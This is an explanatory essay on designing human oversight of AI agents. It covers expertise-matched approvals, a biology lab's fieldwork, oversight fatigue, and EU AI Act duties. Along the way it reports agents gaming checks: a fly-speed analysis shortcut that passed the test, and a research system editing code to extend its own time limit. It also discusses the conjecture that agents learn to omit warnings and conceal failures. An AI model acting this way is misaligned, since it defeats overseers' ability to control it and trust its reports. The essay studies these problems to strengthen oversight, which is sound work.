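Automatic checks catch only some errors. Software can confirm that the old and new totals agree. But if the agent files a $2,000 laptop under repairs instead of equipment, the totals still agree even though the firm's profit is wrong. Someone who knows accounting has to check the categories.

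Bringing in other people takes time. Suppose every colleague also needs three minutes to read the plan, and each person spends one minute on every action they handle. When the accountant runs the agent, the accountant spends seven minutes and an engineer six, for a total of 13. The total is the same when the engineer runs it. When the assistant runs it, the assistant spends four minutes, an accountant seven and an engineer six, for a total of 17, not counting time spent waiting for replies. Those 17 minutes are barely less than it takes to approve all 120 actions, but people who understand the decisions are now making them.

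Colleagues also need to know exactly what to decide. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests mostly started grading the tests themselves. Some later proposed focusing on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with zero or full marks. An accountant told only to "check the transfer" could likewise end up redoing it. A request to review the 15 categories with no exact match in the new system would limit the task.

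### Objections

A system can easily misjudge what a user knows. In Ma and colleagues' study, four experts steered the agent and reviewed its work critically, but three other experts pasted in the instructions, left the work to the agent and reviewed it superficially, much as many novices did. Software that inferred expertise from behaviour would probably have classified those three as novices. They may have needed the extra support meant for novices anyway, since they were supervising like novices. An agent can respond to how someone supervises it without classifying them as an expert or a novice.

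Asking users about their expertise avoids some of the guesswork. The agent could let them set their own level separately for accounting and programming, and offer an "I can't judge this" option beside each request. But users can misjudge themselves too. In the same study, seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the session than they had said they normally were, and none were more involved, although the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. Overestimating users is also a more serious mistake than underestimating them. A beginner treated as an accountant may approve a false set of accounts, whereas unnecessary explanations would take an accountant only a few minutes. When the system is unsure how much a user knows, it should therefore send the decision to somebody else.

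Changing the rules for when an agent asks permission can confuse users, especially if a prompt that appeared yesterday doesn't appear today. The agent can keep the rules fixed during a task, show the current ones in a permanent place and announce any change before it takes effect. It might still tighten the rules mid-task if it meets an unexpected risk, but it should not loosen them without the user's agreement. These restrictions give up some of the flexibility that makes adaptive control attractive, but they let users predict when the agent will ask.

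Inferring expertise also requires monitoring users. *ExPerT* (2026) estimates expertise from what people ask and how they type, and Nargund and colleagues recorded faces and eye movements. An employer could use the same data to rank staff, and employees who suspected this might hide their uncertainty, which would make the estimates less accurate. Letting users set the level of control themselves requires no such data. A system that does infer expertise can use only what the user tells the agent during the task, show the user its estimate, and let them correct or delete it.

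Experts miss errors too, so a design that trusts them with everything will let some through. Ma and colleagues also gave participants a flawed analysis to review without AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes that the text stated openly, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. The automatic checks in the accounts example therefore stay on no matter who is in charge, and even experts have to confirm the deletion. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it.

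Confirmation is still a weak safeguard if people click through it, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The firm would do better to keep the old records for three months so that the deletion can be reversed. Some actions, such as paying a supplier, can't be reversed this way, so people's attention should go to those.

The hardest objection to answer is that novices may never learn if somebody else always makes the difficult decisions. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators whose skills fade because they only watch. The assistant could instead choose the account categories first, then see the accountant's choices and the reasons for them. Once their choices regularly matched, the accountant could check only a sample of the assistant's. This adds work for both, and it may not teach the assistant enough. One novice in Ma and colleagues' study spent the session asking the agent good questions,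 finished almost none of the task and could not recall the specifics afterwards. That session lasted only half an hour, but an assistant at a firm that moves its accounts once a decade won't get much more practice. For a task that rare, it may be better to send the decision to an accountant.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether adapting control to the user helps, researchers could recruit accountants, engineers and people with neither skill, and test their knowledge instead of asking them to rate it. Each person would use an agent on copies of real accounts over several weeks. The researchers would plant errors in a minority of the agent's work, both in the accounting and in the technical steps.

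The researchers would randomly assign people within each occupation to one of five arrangements:

- They approve every action.
- They review the plan and all six consequential actions, whatever they know.
- They choose their own level of control.
- They receive only the decisions that match their tested knowledge, and the rest go to a colleague or an automatic check.
- They receive the same number of decisions, also with a colleague and automatic checks for the rest, but chosen without regard to their knowledge.

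Comparing the matched arrangement only with approving everything would not be enough, because people might do better with matching simply by answering fewer prompts. The second arrangement shows whether a good fixed design does just as well. The last one separates the effect of matching from the effects of a lighter load and a colleague's help.

The main measure would be the share of planted errors that people found and corrected before the errors did damage. Researchers would also need to record how many actions were wrongly refused, how much time everyone involved spent, and how many users switched the controls off. A final task a month later, without any adaptation, would show whether the novices had learned anything.

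Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose people catch 40% of the errors under the fixed design and 55% when control is matched to the user. The 40% figure is close to the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If each person met one planted error, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Planting several errors per person would reduce this number, but less than proportionally, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. Testing accountants, engineers and novices separately would require even more people.

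If the matched group caught more errors than the fixed group in the same total working time, adapting control to each user would be worth the added complexity. If the two groups did equally well, developers could give everyone the same plan review and the same few confirmations, without estimating anyone's expertise.

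## A biology laboratory and the case for support from the organisation

An agent can send a hard decision to a colleague only if one knows the subject and has time to review it. That depends on the organisation more than on the user or the agent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that organisations and agent developers should take on much of the oversight that now falls to users. Their report for the research institute Data & Society draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory.

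The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They ran the agents under fixed conditions and studied the results and traces afterwards, instead of watching the agents work. Checking the agents' output was their job, so they had more time and reason to do it than most users.

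### The right answer by the wrong method

One task used video of fruit flies while a small light switched on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates the averages for each fly first, then averages those across the group.

The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the correct ones to pass the test, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

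Suppose three flies speed up by 1, 5 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5. An agent that looks only at the second fly also gets 5, but it would have got 1 from the first fly. Even when the shortcut gives the right average, it doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge how reliable the result is.

Software is easier to check than a scientific result. A program that gives the right output for every input has largely done its job, however the agent wrote it, and a developer can try new inputs in seconds. A scientific result also needs a sound method, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. The laboratory team knew the answer only because they had built the task as a test.

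But the difference is smaller than it looks. The faulty billing program in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also passed its checks, and a better test would have exposed either mistake. If the team had tried the agent's method on invented data in which every fly's speed was far from the average, the shortcut would have given an obviously wrong answer. Somebody has to think of that test first, though, and the programmers also found it hardest to decide what to test.

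Some checks are quick for a person who knows the subject. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong.

This check takes only a glance, but it misses some errors. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still shows the legs alternating. A shift of one frame would hardly change a fly's average speed, but it could matter in a study of how quickly flies react to light.

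### Four things an overseer needs

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components. The table applies them to the task with the light.

| Component | What it means | In the fly task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Knowing that a correct average can come from a shortcut |
| Observation | Seeing what the agent did and being able to interpret it | Finding the step where it used only one fly |
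| Control | Being able to direct and limit the agent | Requiring a separate average for each fly |
| Timely intervention | Stepping in before a failure does harm | Rerunning the analysis before anyone publishes it |

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that developers of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

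Recording everything agents do isn't enough to make them easy to observe, because the record can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Control can also be weaker than it seems, because a limit isn't reliable if the agent can change it. When Sakana AI, a software company, tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time limit. The system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster.

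Users can also control the agent by giving it fuller instructions, but these take effort to write. The laboratory's team debated whether to give agents only the goal and the data, or also the intermediate steps and helpful code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instructions but cost more to run with the long ones. An instruction to average each fly separately might have prevented the shortcut, but a scientist who has to foresee every such shortcut gains much less from delegating the work.

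The fieldwork describes episodes without counting them, so it can't show how often agents take shortcuts like this, or whether people with all four components catch more errors. It also involved people whose main task was to evaluate agents, so it is better evidence of what careful checking requires than of why busy users stop doing it.

### What developers and organisations could do

Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on any part of a result to see the steps and reasons behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' linked checklist worked in a similar way but did not help people find more wrong answers. Developers who follow the recommendation should therefore measure whether users catch more errors, not only whether they like the links.

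Developers should also explain what each control does and when to use it, and choose what to show according to the task and the user. Passi and Singh suggest, though they did not test this, that an expert doing high-stakes work probably needs a detailed record of the agent's actions, while a novice may need automatic alerts and a simple summary.

Their other recommendations are for deployers, the organisations that decide where to use agents. Before adopting an agent, a deployer should secure access to its logs and the right to an independent review, and decide what counts as an incident. In the laboratory, incidents would include the result based on one fly, even though no data leaked and nothing crashed.

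The deployer should then name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and give them time and training to do so. Reviews also have to cover the agent's work wherever it is reused. If the fly result goes into a shared database, for example, a check on Ryo's computer doesn't protect colleagues who use the figure a year later, so the team needs a record of who checked the figure and a way to withdraw it.

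Passi and Singh warn that without this support, users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that overseeing agents damages the abilities a person needs to oversee them. Their position paper argues from other people's research and presents no new data. Passi also co-wrote it, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

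The claim covers two processes. In the short term, people get tired and approve things carelessly, which a night's sleep can fix. Over months or years, they may lose skill that sleep can't restore, because the agent does the work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators.

Mitchell and colleagues add a third possibility, that careless approvals also affect the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If a developer treats an approval as proof of good work, training can reward whatever gets approved.

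Suppose an agent prices a family's aquarium visits but has to guess the cost of a child's ticket. If its report gives only the saving, 95% of hurried users approve it, but if the report also mentions the guess, some users hesitate and only 70% approve. An agent trained on these approvals learns to leave out the warning. Users then see fewer reasons to check, approve even more readily, and give worse feedback for the next round of training.

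| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People become less attentive as they supervise | Moderate. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command points this way but doesn't settle it. |
| People lose skills when AI does the work | Some. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, among others. |
| Overseeing agents makes people worse at finding errors over the years | Plausible from older research on automation, but no long-term study of agents' users is among the evidence. |
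| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Possible, since developers use human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues give no case involving an agent's permission prompts. |
| The training makes agents' work easier to approve unread | Conjecture, based partly on research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them. |
| Agents learn which failures people overlook | Conjecture, though Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents concealed failures. |

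Much of the evidence on skills concerns people who used AI to do a task, rather than people who oversaw an agent. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't measure whether they could find a mistake in an essay. How someone supervises probably matters too. A programmer still practises a skill when designing tests for an agent's code, but not when only clicking "approve".

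Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the training loop "potential", because nobody has shown the whole loop operating in an agent. But the individual links are credible enough to justify developers checking whether approvals come from people who looked at the work.

### Six remedies

One remedy is to make people think at a few chosen moments. Before seeing the agent's result, Ryo could write down how the analysis should treat each fly, then compare that with what the agent did. This prevents anchoring on the agent's answer. Before an important approval, the software could also display a question, such as what evidence would change the user's mind. If these questions appear too often, users may type anything to get past them.

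With batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. A scientist could review the results from 30 videos at once and notice that the flies in one appear to move twice as fast, which would be harder to see in 30 separate requests spread over an afternoon. Batch review suits work that the user can still undo.

An organisation can also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the overseer finds. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of threats into X-rays of luggage. The laboratory might occasionally swap an agent's correct analysis for one that uses a single fly. Software would have to restore the correct analysis after the review, so that a planted error the overseer missed wasn't published.

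Planted errors may also keep people attentive by making errors less rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding nine harmless imitations gives the overseer about ten things to find instead of one. This should help if people pay attention in proportion to how often they find something. It could backfire if they learn to recognise the imitations or assume that a real error is another test.

Someone who finds six of ten planted errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a ranking of employees based on ten errors each would largely reflect luck. If a team finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The rate also depends on the errors chosen, as the programmers had very different results on the billing and timetable defects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that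 such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of doing the job well.

Breaks and rotation deal with tiredness. Two scientists could take turns, one reviewing agents' work in the morning and the other in the afternoon, with each doing unassisted research for the rest of the day. Mitchell and colleagues cite American rules that limit how long flight crews can be on duty. Rest will not prevent every mistake, however, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session.

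To keep their skills, people can regularly do the work without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that pilots have to do this. If a scientist analyses one video in 20 by hand and each takes two hours, the practice takes two of the 40 hours that the agent could save. It also gives the scientist an independent answer to compare with the agent's.

Finally, the work can be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it. A scientist who needs a result for a paper due on Friday has a reason not to check the analysis too closely, so a colleague could review it instead. The colleague may know less about what the scientist wanted and will need time to learn. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to stop rewarding sheer volume of output, because a daily quota gives reviewers a reason to hurry too.

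Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of these measures together, but they have not tested any combination on people who oversee agents. The measures also suit organisations better than individuals. A freelancer can take breaks and practise without AI, but has no one to rotate with and can't test their own vigilance with planted errors, because they would know where the errors were. The agent's developer would have to plant them.

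### Removing effort and adding it

Auto mode takes work away from the user, while Mitchell and colleagues want to add work of a different kind. Anthropic and OpenAI remove routine approvals, most of which concern harmless actions. Mitchell and colleagues would have users think more before a small number of important decisions, and they too recommend automatic checks and fewer approvals to make room for this. The earlier accounts example both cut routine approvals and added thought before important decisions.

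People still disagree about whether to make users do more than they would choose to. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer systems without measures that reduce overreliance (trusting AI more than it deserves). The experiment they cite showed that making people think before accepting an AI's advice could reduce overreliance. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction could therefore drop a measure that works.

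Users' complaints are also sometimes justified, since the extra work of planning brought He and colleagues' participants little benefit on average. Extra effort is easiest to defend when it uses knowledge that the person has and the agent lacks, and when there is evidence that it catches errors. Even then, users may switch off an oversight measure if they can. An employer can require it, but people can still comply without paying attention, so the employer needs a way to check whether it works, such as planting errors to see if users catch them.

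### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their argument. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, so redesigning work around a temporary difficulty would be a mistake. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions while its plan is still changing. They also point to users' own reports of declining attention and to the brain study. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, and cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

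The comparison with search engines is the best of these replies. Users' reports and brain measurements are weak evidence of how many errors people catch, and a more capable agent may make fewer errors overall even if some kinds become more common. People do adapt, but perhaps by saving effort. Salerno and colleagues' respondents often became less careful with experience. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved, but they saw the scores for their earlier work, and users at work rarely get such feedback.

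The second objection is that better explanations, traces and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help but reply that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. Even with better displays, a tired employee still needs a break, and accounting work still needs a reviewer who knows accounting. The experiments on Magentic-UI's traces support this reply. It is weaker against tools that don't depend on the user's attention, such as sandboxes and backups. Better tools may therefore remove more of the burden than Mitchell and colleagues allow, although someone still has to decide what the agent should be doing.

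The third objection is that training will align agents so closely with what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They add that training on people's preferences can't fix the problem if people prefer confident answers to accurate ones. These points are convincing for today's agents. Mitchell and colleagues also note that laws already require oversight, but this argument is weaker because a legal duty doesn't show that the oversight works.

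They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, so human feedback corrects the models less. That may be true, but it weakens their warning about the training loop, because users' careless approvals can do less harm to an agent when its developer relies less on user approvals.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification depends largely on a system's purpose, so an agent that tidies receipts or analyses fly videos would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

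The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build some measures into the system and specify others for the deployer to carry out.

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to:

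- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Deployers of certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Both will confirm only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if the same faces fool them both.

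The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to what Passi and Singh ask for. However, a further paragraph in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for the oversight measures. The article sets no limit, for example, on how many decisions one person may review in a day.

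These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the rules for the uses listed above now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery follow in 2028.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no test of whether it is. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily stop it. The article doesn't mention fatigue or the loss of skill over time. According to the World Economic Forum article, a regulation can guarantee that someone has the chance to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper with a title similar to that of Passi and Singh's paper,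 also criticises the Act's assumptions about human judgement. The general wording can be defended, since a single rule could hardly suit both a credit score and a power station, and technical standards could add the detail later.

General wording also makes it easy to comply on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

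Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort 600 job applications, and a trained recruiter has one 7.5-hour day to confirm its decisions. The recruiter is authorised to overrule the agent and has a stop button and a note about automation bias, but has only 45 seconds per application. Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is long enough to notice that the agent has rejected a good candidate. The employer could find out by adding some applications with deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the recruiter corrects.
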